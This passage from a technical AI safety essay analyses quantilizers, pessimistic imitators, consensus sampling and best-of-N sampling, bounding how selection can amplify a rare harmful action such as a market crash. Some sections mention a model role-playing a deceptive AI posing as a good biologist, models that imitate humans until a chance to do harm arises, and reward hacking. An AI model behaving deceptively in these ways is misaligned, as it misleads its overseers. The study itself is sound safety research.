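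In the second group, a very good predictor would also leave the quantilizer nothing to select from. A poor predictor leaves plenty of spread, but much of it reflects the model's ignorance rather than anything people might do. Asking many people the same question gives a more meaningful spread and some repeated observations, though not many. If none of 1,000 traders chooses an action, the probability of a human choosing it could still be as high as 0.3%, which selection at q = 0.01 could raise to 30%.

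Log loss alone doesn't determine what a model does in new situations either. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every question can be answered 0 or 1, and the demonstrator always answers 0. The two hypotheses are that only 0 is correct and that both answers are. If the model may follow any policy that is always correct under at least one of these hypotheses, then a policy that answers 0 to every recorded question and 1 to every new one has the highest possible likelihood. If only 0 is correct and most questions are new, that policy is nearly always wrong.

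One approach is to learn which answers are good without trying to match the demonstrator's probabilities. This works well when the set of possible reward functions is small. It can't supply a quantilizer's base distribution, because a quantilizer needs those probabilities. The quantilizer's designers also can't narrow the set of reward functions, because they are trying to guard against a harm they can't describe.

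### Selecting among answers people actually gave

One procedure avoids the estimation problem by having N people answer the question at hand, with each answer a draw from H. The procedure ranks the answers by utility and picks one at random from the best m, where m = qN. With N = 100 and q = 0.01, it picks the best answer.

For any given set of answers a₁, …, a_N, the expected cost of the chosen one is the average over the best m, and since costs are never negative,

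$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{best } m} c(a_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(a_i).$$

Now average over which answers people happen to give. Each term on the right becomes the human expected cost, so

$$\mathbb{E}[c(\text{chosen})] \;\le\; \frac{N}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c] \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c].$$

This is Taylor's bound with the humans' expected cost on the right-hand side and no extra multiplicative factor or additive slack. It requires no upper limit on costs and no probability estimates. The answers need not be independent, as long as each one individually follows H.

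In the running example, 100 traders each propose a trade, and the chance that at least one proposes the crash is just under 0.0001. The system picks the crash if anyone proposes it and cannot crash the market in this way otherwise, so the overall risk is what the designers accepted.

The guarantee holds on average over draws, but the ratios can be enormous for a particular draw. Once someone has proposed the crash, its probability is 1, a million times the probability under the human distribution. This matters if the designers collect 100 answers once and reuse them all year. The expected number of crashes is the same as with fresh answers, but the designers now face a 1 in 10,000 chance that every decision in the year is a crash. Collecting fresh answers avoids this but requires 100 human answers per decision.

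The same argument applies to an extremely simple imitator, one that repeats a randomly chosen answer from its record and never does anything else. Write M_S for the imitator trained on a record S. For the cost bound to hold on average over records, with a multiplier of C/q, it is enough that

$$\mathbb{E}_S[M_S(a)] \le C\,H(a) \quad\text{for every } a.$$

The copying imitator meets this condition with C = 1, because an action's frequency in the record, averaged over possible records, equals the probability that the human takes it. No single copy has a useful upper bound on its likelihood ratio, but the copies' overestimates and underestimates of each action's probability cancel exactly on average.

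A model that generalizes loses this balance. If it sometimes gives probability to a trade that humans never make, the average over records is positive while H(a) is zero, so no C is large enough. A model that puts 98% of its probability on copying and 2% on new trades may look almost the same as a copier, but 2% is twice q, so if the new trades score highest, the quantilizer will choose only from them.

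Generalization is hard to avoid, because the record holds at most one answer to any given question. Using answers to similar questions is already generalization, and whether those answers still follow H depends on whether the questions are similar in the ways that affect the answers.

### Filtering before imitating

Carey's experiments reverse the usual order by first selecting the best-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations and then training the imitator on them. In a single repeated situation, the argument above applies to the selected demonstrations, so on average they satisfy the 1/q bound. Because no selection follows training, it can't multiply the imitator's errors. But the imitator has only qn demonstrations to learn from, which makes its errors larger.

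Whether it is better to imitate or filter first depends on how fast the error shrinks with more demonstrations. If the error from n demonstrations is K/n for some constant K, imitating first gives an error of K/(qn) after selection, and filtering first gives the same error because it leaves qn demonstrations to learn from. If the error is instead K/√n, imitating first gives K/(q√n) and filtering first gives K/√(qn), which is smaller by a factor of 1/√q, or 10 at q = 0.01.

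Both rates occur in practice. Joshi and colleagues, building on the work of Foster and colleagues, bound how far an imitator trained by log loss falls short of its demonstrator. The bound shrinks as 1/n when the demonstrator is optimal for the reward in question and as 1/√n in general. If the reward is 1 for every harmless action and 0 for a harmful one, people who never do harm are optimal. The faster rate therefore applies to harms that humans almost never cause, and the slower one to harms that are common. With a trillion candidate policies, 99% confidence and a million demonstrations, their formulas give the following limits on the harm that imitation error adds, as a share of the worst possible cost:

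| Kind of harm | Imitate 1,000,000, then select the top 1% | Keep the top 10,000, then imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans never cause it (1/n) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Humans may cause it often (1/√n) | no guarantee (the formula exceeds 100%) | 14% |

Filtering first therefore doesn't improve the bounds for the crash. It doesn't improve the upper bound for unseen actions either. An action missing from all million demonstrations has a human probability of at most 0.000003, or at most 0.0003 after selection. An action missing from the 10,000 filtered demonstrations has a probability of at most 3/10,000 in the filtered distribution, which is also 0.0003. Neither case gives a lower bound above zero.

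Imitating first has a practical advantage because one model can be used with many utility functions, whereas filtering requires a new model for each. The comparison also assumes that the candidate policies can represent the best 1% of human behaviour as accurately as they represent all of it.

Carey notes that the theoretical guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, and that a learned approximation may do worse. The results are consistent with this. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball had a theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward could only be a penalty. Yet the quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The amount of data may be part of the reason. At q = 0.01, the filter leaves about four of the 380 pinball games and nine of the 901 Mountain Car runs, compared with 38 in Hopper. With five training runs per setting, the study cannot separate this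 explanation from differences between the environments.

Filtering is also harder to interpret when the demonstrations come from different situations. The highest-scoring 1% of a year's trades may come mostly from a few days when prices rose and almost anything made money. An imitator trained on them learns what people do when prices rise, but the designers may use it when prices fall. To find the best *decisions*, they would have to compare each trade with what other people would have done in the same market, but the record contains only the trade that was made.

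## A pessimistic imitator that underestimates every action

A record of human decisions gives no lower bound on the probability of an action nobody took, so a learner that must never exceed the human's probability for an action has to underestimate it. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) construct an imitator that does this by giving every action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the human what to do.

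### Three models and four actions

The pessimistic imitator, like an ordinary Bayesian one, has a countable list of weighted models of the human and updates the weights whenever the human picks an action. Its own actions don't change the weights, since they carry no information about the human. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. A smaller α lets it keep more models, up to a maximum of 1/α.

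Suppose four models of a trader have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The minimum weight is 0.095 for the third model, which stays, and 0.1 for the fourth, which drops out.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sell | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hold | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.199999 | 0.19 |
| Crash trade | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
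| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.890001 |

The imitator takes each action with the probability in the last column and asks the trader in the remaining 11% of cases. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models instead, and models 1 and 2 alone would bring the probability of the crash trade to 0.011. That is more than q = 0.01, so a quantilizer that ranked the trade highest would make it every time.

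Suppose model 3 is exactly right about the trader. Each entry in the last column is the lowest of the models' entries for that action, so it cannot exceed model 3's. Hence M(a) ≤ H(a) for every action, which is a ratio cap of C = 1. The same cap holds if model 1 or model 2 is the right one, so we don't need to know which model is right.

The outcome depends heavily on α. At α = 0.2, the third model would fall short of the 0.19 weight it needs, so the imitator would drop it. The lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to the crash trade would then be 0.01, and selection would make the crash certain.

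### Keeping the true model

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps this model at every step. To limit the chance of failure to δ, the designers need α to be at most δw. If w is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, α must be at most one in a billion.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's current weight, which starts at 1/w. When the human acts, the update does not increase this inverse in expectation. A non-negative quantity with this property has a chance of at most α/w of ever reaching 1/α. While the inverse stays below 1/α, the true model's weight is above α, and the model passes the test because all the weights add up to 1.

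If the true model drops out, nothing limits the imitator's probabilities, possibly for as long as it runs. So the probability of a crash in any one decision is at most 0.0001 + δ. This δ is easier to tolerate than additive slack in M because selection does not multiply it. Whether the true model drops out depends on the human's answers, not on how the agent chooses its actions. A δ of 0.000001 adds 1% to the risk the designers accepted, while the same additive slack could double that risk.

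### Taking a slice of probability q

A quantilizer can select directly from probabilities that sum to less than 1, as long as their total is at least q. When the true model is among those kept,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{M(a)}{q} \le \frac{H(a)}{q},$$

which is Taylor's cap relative to the human and not merely relative to the imitator. In the example, the crash trade gets a probability of 0.0001.

The same holds for whole plans. The imitator's probability for a sequence is a product of factors that are each no larger than the human's, so the ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's is still at most 1 for the plan of 1,000 small trades. With a cap of 1.01 per step, the cap for the whole plan would have been about 21,000. Disagreement between the models still compounds, but it lowers the total probability instead of raising the cap. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.99 at each step,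 the probabilities of all 1,000-step plans add up to only about 0.004%.

Underestimating every action can make the quantilizer less useful. Since every action's cap is at or below its cap under H, the quantilizer's expected utility cannot exceed that of a quantilizer selecting from H. It can never select an excellent action if even one kept model assigns that action probability zero.

In their 2024 paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as a base policy for reinforcement learning. An agent's KL divergence from the human is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, because the extra term for the imitator's errors, ln C, is zero. They summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

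Software is usually written for probabilities that sum to 1, so a programmer may divide the imitator's probabilities by their total, m. This raises the cap from 1 to 1/m, and the cost bound's multiplier becomes 1/(mq).

| Total probability m | Multiplier at q = 0.01 | Largest crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 112 | 0.00011 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

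The designers can detect this problem because they can compute m before each decision, which they cannot do for the ratio cap of an ordinary imitator. They can then compensate by raising q to q/m.

That repair stops working when m is below q, because q/m would then exceed 1. Suppose m = 0.004. If every available action gets probability M(a)/q, the probabilities add up to only 40%. If the agent asks the human in the other 60% of cases, the multiplier rises only from 100 to 100.6, since the human's own choices carry ordinary human risk. If the designers instead force the agent to act every time, the multiplier is at least 250, even though the agent is no longer selecting among actions.

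If the agent asked only when m fell below q, then with m at 0.89 it would never ask, so it would never learn which of its models was right. The designers can instead make it ask with probability 1 − m, as the original imitator does, and quantilize otherwise. An action's probability is then at most (1 − m)H(a) + mH(a)/q, which is still no more than H(a)/q.

### How often it asks

The theorem on questions bounds the expected sum, over the whole infinite future, of the cube of the probability of asking:

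$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-m_t)^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A sum of this kind can only be finite if the probability of asking tends to zero. The number of questions may still be infinite. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, its cubes would have a finite sum but the probabilities themselves would not. The theorem also implies that when a run is 1,000 times longer, the limit on its average rate of asking is ten times lower.

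Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem about a travel agent with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12 (about half a million) possible models of the agent. A client quits once the recommendations are at least 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own, or as soon as a recommendation lacks a feature they always want.

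With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 steps (1.5%), averaged over 20 random seeds, and no client ever quit. But in five of every eight steps, no client wanted anything and all the models agreed, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

The run also shows how pessimistic the rule is. After 1,000 steps, the model that the evidence strongly favoured gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.222. The imitator used 0.111 because it still kept a model about four million times less likely.

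The theorem's bound is far too loose to explain this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, its right-hand side is about 2 × 10^50, while the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The toy problem is also an easy case, because the true model is on the list by construction and there is no rare, high-scoring action for an optimizer to find.

Another theorem concerns bad events that may depend on everything that happens over t steps. It assumes that the world responds in the same way whether the human or the imitator took an action. Let p be the probability of the event if the human acted throughout, and s the right-hand side of the bound on questions. The probability that the event occurs while the true model is still among those kept is at most

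$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

Unlike earlier theory of imitation, this requires no ceiling on how bad the event is. But the bound shrinks only as a power of 1/ln(1/p). For an event as rare as the crash, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless t²s is below about 2,070. Even with two actions, w = 1/2 and α = 0.1, s is 120,000.

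The bound is weak because it also counts the actions the human takes when asked. The imitator's and human's choices together can make an action up to 2 − m times as likely as it would be under the human alone, or 1.11 times in the example with three models. These factors multiply over time. Their product stays small when the imitator rarely asks, but the bad event might consist of exactly those unusual histories in which it keeps asking. For a quantilizer's own choices, the inequality M(a) ≤ H(a) is much more useful.

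### What the guarantee costs

The true policy has to be on the list of models, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. The cost bound can still hold under a somewhat weaker condition. For any particular harmful action, it is enough that one of the kept models does not overestimate the action's probability, and this can be a different model for each action.

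However, the survival theorem covers only a model that is exactly right. Suppose one candidate is right about the crash but slightly wrong about ordinary trades, so that its forward KL is 0.01 nats worse than a rival's. After 10,000 human answers, its weight relative to the rival will typically have fallen by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. Unless α is smaller than e^-100, the imitator drops this candidate. The rival may well assign the crash too high a probability, because errors on rare actions barely affect forward KL.

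Designers must also estimate w to set α, and the 2022 paper offers no general guidance on how. An estimate that is too high may exclude the true model, while one that is too low leads to more questions. Because α must be below w, the bound on the number of questions grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. Starting with a long run of human decisions would help, because the resulting weights can serve as the new prior.

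A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post announcing the result, gave a hard case for the number of questions. In a simplified version, a million models of a predictable human are equally likely. Each wrong model predicts every action correctly except one, and no two err at the same step. At almost every step, one model's prediction differs from the rest, so the imitator has to ask nearly a million times. The number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/w in the worst case. One author agreed and added that the proved bound is worse than that.

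The author considered the case unrealistic, because real observations eliminate a large share of the wrong models at once, and the number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The commenter was more worried about models that predict the human perfectly until a good opportunity to do harm arises. If such a model can be 100 bits shorter than the true one, roughly 2^100 of them may outweigh it. The author doubted that harmful models would be shorter, since each must contain a way of predicting the human and a way of deciding when to stop. They did not settle whether harmful models can be shorter, which matters more than any constant in the theorems.

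The imitator differs most from an ordinary Bayesian one in new situations. After an unprecedented event, M gives zero probability to the near-optimal, inhuman plan that the twin hypotheses predict, because the true model gives it zero. But any twin heavy enough to be kept also gives ordinary human actions a probability near zero, so the lowest probability for those actions falls to near zero too. In an extreme case, the imitator gives every action zero probability and can only ask.

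This is the right way to fail if a competent person is available in time. A trader may not be available in time, and a commenter on the announcement raised the possibility that many such systems would stop at once. A new kind of market event could cause this.

Finally, nobody can run the full construction. Restricting the list to programs that finish in linear time makes the imitator computable but still impractical. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues called a tractable approximation an open question. They thought an ensemble of models might be progress toward one, but were reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

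### Taking the minimum over a few real models

Taking the lowest probability over a small number of trained networks is practical, and it has a precedent in research on copyright protection. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) trains two models on separate parts of a dataset, so that a work appearing once can influence only one of them, and then samples from the rescaled minimum of the two. Before rescaling, the minimum has a total probability of 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the models. The rescaled distribution therefore assigns any output at most 1/(1 − TV) times the probability that either model assigns it, which is the same cap of 1/m.

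*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) generalizes the idea and shows how to sample without listing every possible output. In its most cautious setting, the procedure picks one of the models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that output, divided by the average across the models. Otherwise it abstains. In the example above, the three models together propose the crash trade about 1% of the time, and the procedure accepts one in 10,000 of those proposals, so it outputs the trade with the required probability of one in a million.

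Allowing R attempts before abstaining raises the cap to at most R. Kalai and colleagues also prove that if the system cannot abstain, no method can guarantee a cap below 1/m relative to every model. Rescaling is therefore the best option for an agent that must always act.

A quantilizer can use this procedure directly as its base distribution. Each attempt yields a given action with at most that action's lowest estimated probability. If an agent makes 100 attempts and picks the best-scoring accepted action, its probability of picking any given action is at most 100 times that lowest estimate.

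The image experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows why strict pessimism is hard to use. Two of three sources generated ordinary pictures with the model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a credit card number in each picture. Taking the lowest of the three probabilities would have made the system abstain almost always, because the third source gave zero probability to every picture except its own. The researchers instead averaged the two lowest probabilities. With one attempt per prompt, the system abstained on 37% of 30 prompts, and with four attempts it never abstained. It never returned a picture with a hidden number. The two sources of ordinary pictures were the same model, so they agreed perfectly.

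Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that independently trained language models may agree very little on long texts. They suggest using a small, trusted model as a common reference, with larger models supplying short hints. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies the minimum token by token to two reference models and finds that it abstains far more often than a gentler rule that amounts to taking the median of three models. On K2.6, one of the models tested, the service removed unlikely tokens before sampling, and at some points the two reference models had no continuation in common. The median is less protective because it stays below the human probability only if at least two of the three models' probabilities do.

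Designers can eliminate abstention if they accept additive slack again. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies consensus sampling to return one of the rejected candidates when every attempt fails. This adds a term of up to (1 − m)^R to its bound on risk. With m = 0.5 and R = 10 attempts, that term is about 0.001, which a 0.01-quantilizer could multiply by 100, to about 10%.

No procedure of this kind helps when all the models make the same mistake. A few networks trained by log loss on similar data can easily share one, and ordinary networks give at least a little probability to everything, including actions that no human takes. If five of them each give the crash trade a probability of 0.0001, the minimum is also 0.0001. The imitator almost never abstains, so its abstentions give little warning, and the quantilizer crashes the market in 1% of its decisions.

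## Best-of-N sampling from a language model

Developers usually draw N answers from a language model trained on human text, score them and keep the highest-scoring one, rather than compute a cut-off at the top fraction q. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe this method, called best-of-N sampling, as widely used. It is very nearly a quantilizer, with the language model as the imitator M.

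### N draws in place of a fraction q

Best-of-N can return an answer a only if a is among the N draws. Each draw equals a with probability M(a), so the chance that at least one of them does is at most N times M(a). If B is the distribution of the returned answer, then

$$B(a) \le 1-(1-M(a))^N \le N\,M(a).$$

Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the model, whatever the scores are. N therefore takes the place of 1/q in the quantilizer's bound, and the expected cost under B is at most N times the expected cost under M. The factor of N applies to the complete answer, however many tokens it contains.

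*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives how the multiplier varies with an answer's score. If the model's answers are ranked from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the multiplier at rank u is N·u^(N−1), the density of the best of N independent draws. With 100 draws, the multiplier is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer above the 99th percentile by 100 and discards the rest.

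Best-of-100 thus has the same cap as the quantilizer, but the average rank of its answer is lower, at 0.990 compared with 0.995. Best-of-N needs 199 draws to reach 0.995, which almost doubles the cap. However, best-of-100 is a little less exposed to the worst case. If the model makes the crash trade 1% of the time and the trade scores highest, best-of-100 crashes the market in 63% of decisions and the quantilizer in all of them.

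Sriraman and Block derive the quantilizer in a different way, though they don't call it that. They maximize the learned score minus a penalty on any probability that exceeds a fixed multiple of the model's. This penalty is the hockey-stick divergence again. With a multiple of 100 and a penalty weight equal to the highest possible score, the solution is to sample from the model's top 1% of answers, as a 0.01-quantilizer does.

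To approximate it, they draw N answers and pick one at random from the best N/100. With 1,000 draws and the best ten, the cap is still 100, by the same averaging argument that applied to answers collected from people. The crash probability in the example is then about 88%. The advantage over best-of-N is that extra draws no longer raise the cap. (The paper says the total variation distance from the exact quantilizer is at most 1/N. That can't be right in general, since with 100 draws and only the best one kept, the distance is about 0.37. The limit of 1/N does hold for the loss in win rate, meaning the chance of outscoring a fresh answer from the model.)

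### A prompt for a good person's plan

All these caps are relative to the model. Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* was early in describing the difficulty this creates. To get a base distribution for a task, Jermyn suggests a prompt in which a good person who wants to accomplish the task is about to explain how to do it. The model's continuations are then candidate plans.

A single draw gives roughly what a random good person would do. Such a plan is very unlikely to lead to world takeover, but it is about as unlikely to solve a hard problem like quantum chemistry. Asking for a plan from someone "good and extremely capable" improves the plans but adds some risk, because a capable biologist might invent a beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

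With many draws, the model can role-play the same biologist on the best day of their life, or a biologist more capable than anyone alive. It can also role-play a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn expected rarer samples to be increasingly likely to come from something non-human, and wasn't sure how to avoid this.

The cost bound applies very differently to these possibilities. A real biologist's best idea already has some small probability under H, and selection from an accurate model makes it at most N times as likely. A deceptive AI's plan has practically no probability under H, if H is the distribution of plans that good people would write. If the model produces such a plan once in 10,000 draws, the imitator-to-human ratio is enormous, possibly infinite. If these plans score highest, best-of-100 returns one about 1% of the time.

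Some of this ratio can come from the prompt, even if the model predicts human text perfectly. Jermyn notes that the model might sample a person who isn't so good but thinks they are, and who still satisfies the prompt. If one in 1,000 people who call themselves good would crash the market for a profit, compared with one in a million of the traders the designers had in mind, the ratio is 1,000 without any prediction error. Fiction can also raise the ratio, because people write about villains' schemes far more often than they carry them out.

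Jermyn concluded that quantilizing offers little advantage over the underlying generative model, because it adds danger along with power. It also takes a lot of compute, since a hundred draws give only 6.6 bits of selection and each further bit doubles the number of draws. Jermyn doubted that this could compete with training bigger models for longer. That doubt looks weaker now that best-of-N is common, but the argument about danger doesn't depend on it.

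A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than non-generative systems, such as maximizers, not to make generative models safer. Even then, the commenter said, the training distribution has to be safe and the task can't need very hard filtering. This is a fair reading of Taylor's theorem, which only limits how much worse a quantilizer can be than its base, so the quantilizer's safety still depends on the base's. The same commenter thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the filtering.

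Another commenter suggested training the model on its own best outputs, so that its standard for good biology research gradually rises. Jermyn found this somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but not very comforting, because a continuous path could lead from a median human to a dangerous model. The caps from each round also multiply, so three rounds that each keep the top tenth allow a factor of 1,000, even before counting the errors of each new model.

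### The coverage profile

Best-of-N also has to find good answers, and this depends on the opposite ratio. If people give a brilliant answer 10% of the time and the model gives it once in 100,000 draws, best-of-100 will almost never return it. Chen and colleagues measure this problem by the share of human behaviour that the model underrates by a factor of N or more, which they call the *coverage profile*:

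$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(H\|M) = \Pr_{a\sim H}\left[\frac{H(a)}{M(a)} \ge N\right].$$

The best possible value of the profile is zero. The human-to-imitator ratio for the brilliant answer is 10,000, so the answer adds 0.1 to the profile for every N up to 10,000.

Best-of-N can nearly match human performance if the scores are correct and the coverage profile is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, if the coverage profile at N, Cov_N, is at most one half, then 2N·ln(1/ε) draws bring the expected reward to within Cov_N + ε of the human level. For example, suppose the model underestimates the probability of 2% of human behaviour by a factor of 100 or more. With ε = 0.01, about 920 draws give an expected reward at most 0.03 below the human level.

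In the worst case, best-of-N also needs Cov_2N to be small. Suppose the reward is 1 for answers that the model gives at most 1/(2N) times as often as a person does, and 0 for all others. A person gives one of these answers with probability Cov_2N, and N draws from the model include one with at most half that probability. The expected reward of best-of-N is therefore lower than the person's by at least half of Cov_2N.

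The answers in the human record need not be excellent. If people solve a problem 10% of the time, a model that covers human behaviour well also covers the correct solutions, though less well, because the threshold and the share of behaviour that the model may miss both rise tenfold.

### Why cross-entropy can mislead

Developers usually judge a language model by its cross-entropy, which is its average log loss on human text. Cross-entropy equals forward KL plus a constant, and a small forward KL implies good coverage. But the implied number of draws, roughly exp(KL/ε) for a shortfall of ε, can be absurdly large. For a total forward KL of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and a shortfall of 10%, it is e^100, or about 10^43.

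Real models do far better than this, because a few badly underrated answers can dominate the KL divergence while making up a small share of behaviour. When a model that copies observed frequencies gives probability zero to a rare action missing from the record, forward KL is infinite, but the model has lost only that action's share of human behaviour. Chen and colleagues show that for n demonstrations this share is very likely at most of the order of 1/n, because a more common action would have appeared often enough for the model to underrate it by at most a factor of 2. (This is the missing mass again, for a single action.)

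It is reasonable to ignore a rare action if the only loss is a rare good answer, but not if the action is harmful, because selection can make a rare harmful action common when the model gives it too much probability.

Cross-entropy can improve while best-of-N gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Every graph had four valid paths, and the demonstrator chose one by a parity rule. In fine-tuning, the demonstrator used one rule on 90% of the graphs and its opposite on the other 10%. The model could not learn to tell which rule applied, although the graph contained that information. Over 50,000 training steps, forward KL fell steadily, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened in the second half of training, as the model stopped following the less common rule.

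A model that predicts better can be a worse source of candidates, as a simplified version of this case shows. Suppose a model can't distinguish the rules and splits its probability evenly between the two paths they prescribe. Its forward KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A 90–10 split lowers this to 0.33 nats, but five draws then include the demonstrator's path only 94% of the time, compared with 97% for the even split.

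Another experiment varied the path length, using 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In 5%, the demonstrator followed a rule too difficult for the model to learn from 512,000 examples, and in 1% it chose at random among 16 paths. Over 16 training runs, the median final KL grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile hardly changed. Guessing evenly among the valid paths on the difficult 5% would have this effect. Those graphs have 16 valid paths with 8 layers and 4,096 with 24, so guessing adds 0.14 nats to forward KL in the first case and 0.42 in the second. In both cases, the model underrates the right path by a factor of ten or more on the same 5% of problems.

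### What next-token training guarantees

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* explains why ordinary training tends to produce good coverage. Suppose H is among the candidate models and training picks the one with the lowest log loss on n demonstrations. Then for any N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(H\|M) \lesssim \frac{1}{\ln N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(k\ln N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

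The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and k is another constant. 𝒩(ε) is the number of representative models needed so that every candidate has a representative whose log-probabilities are within ε of its own for every possible answer.

The first term uses a fine count and shrinks slowly as N grows. Raising N from 10 to 10,000 divides it by four. The second term accounts for behaviour that the record doesn't show. It needs only a coarse count, because the proof just has to show that a model with poor coverage misses many of the recorded answers. Rough descriptions of the candidates are enough to count those misses. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the answers. Chen and colleagues prove that neither term can be removed in general.

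The proof relies on log loss's heavy penalty for underrating human answers, so the theorem, too, leaves the imitator-to-human ratio without a limit.

Even as a guarantee of usefulness, the theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that training finds the lowest loss exactly. For one family of simple sequence models, a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can reintroduce a dependence on length, though normalizing the gradients removes it. The second is that H is among the candidates. If it isn't, minimizing log loss can select a model with worse coverage than another candidate that is within a small factor of H on every answer, no matter how many demonstrations there are. For choosing between saved versions of a model, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead of log loss. It counts the recorded answers to which each version assigns a probability at least N times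 lower than a rival does, and picks the version whose highest count against any rival is lowest.

The profile can't be measured from data when the demonstrators are human, because it depends on H's probabilities, which are unknown. If a student model instead learns from a teacher model with known probabilities, a developer could compute both ratios for any answer, and so check the cost bound's ratio as well.

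### Perfect coverage and a harmful surplus

Three actions are enough to separate the two ratios.

| Action | Human probability H | Model probability M | H/M | M/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | 0.899999 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Clever trade | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Crash trade | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |

The model doesn't underestimate any action's probability by more than 11%, so its coverage profile is zero for every N of 2 or more. If the clever trade scores highest, best-of-100 picks it 99.99% of the time. If the crash trade scores highest, best-of-100 picks it in 87% of decisions, and a 0.01-quantilizer picks it every time.

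If the crash were rarer among humans, at one in a trillion, and the model stayed the same, the coverage profile would still be zero, but the imitator-to-human ratio would rise to 20 billion. If humans never made the trade, the ratio would be infinite. None of this changes the profile, because it averages over what humans do.

A stricter kind of coverage helps only a little. The worst-case objective of Gu and colleagues, applied to an imitator, would cap H(a)/M(a) for every action. If the cap were 1.01, which is far better than anyone could hope to prove, the model would have to give every ordinary trade at least 99% of its human probability, but the remaining 1% could all go to the crash. Selection at q = 0.01 would then raise the crash's probability to 99%. Keeping the crash within twice its human probability would require a cap of about 1.000001.

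Coverage limits the total surplus, and a developer who could cap the ratio of human to model probability just above 1 would have something like a total variation guarantee. The coverage profile at N = 100 is much weaker. It allows a model to give every human answer a fiftieth of its proper probability and put the other 98% on things no human would do.

### Scores, draws and further training

Work from 2026 gives a more exact account of usefulness but doesn't close this gap. Sriraman and Block bound how far their top-fraction sampler falls behind any comparison policy in win rate. When the comparison policy is human, the bound has three terms, up to constants. The first is 1/q times the share of answer pairs that the learned score puts in the wrong order. The second is the total amount by which H exceeds 1/q times M, which is a measure of coverage. The third is 1/N, which approaches zero as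 the number of draws grows.

Sriraman and Block say their method provably eliminates reward hacking, the selection of answers that score well but are bad. This is true in that the win rate no longer declines as N grows. But a win rate counts a market crash as one lost comparison, so crashing the market in 1% of decisions lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point. They also prove that a small rate of misordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

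Even a model that covers the good answers can do worse with more draws. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls towards zero. The incorrect answers catch up after roughly N* draws, where

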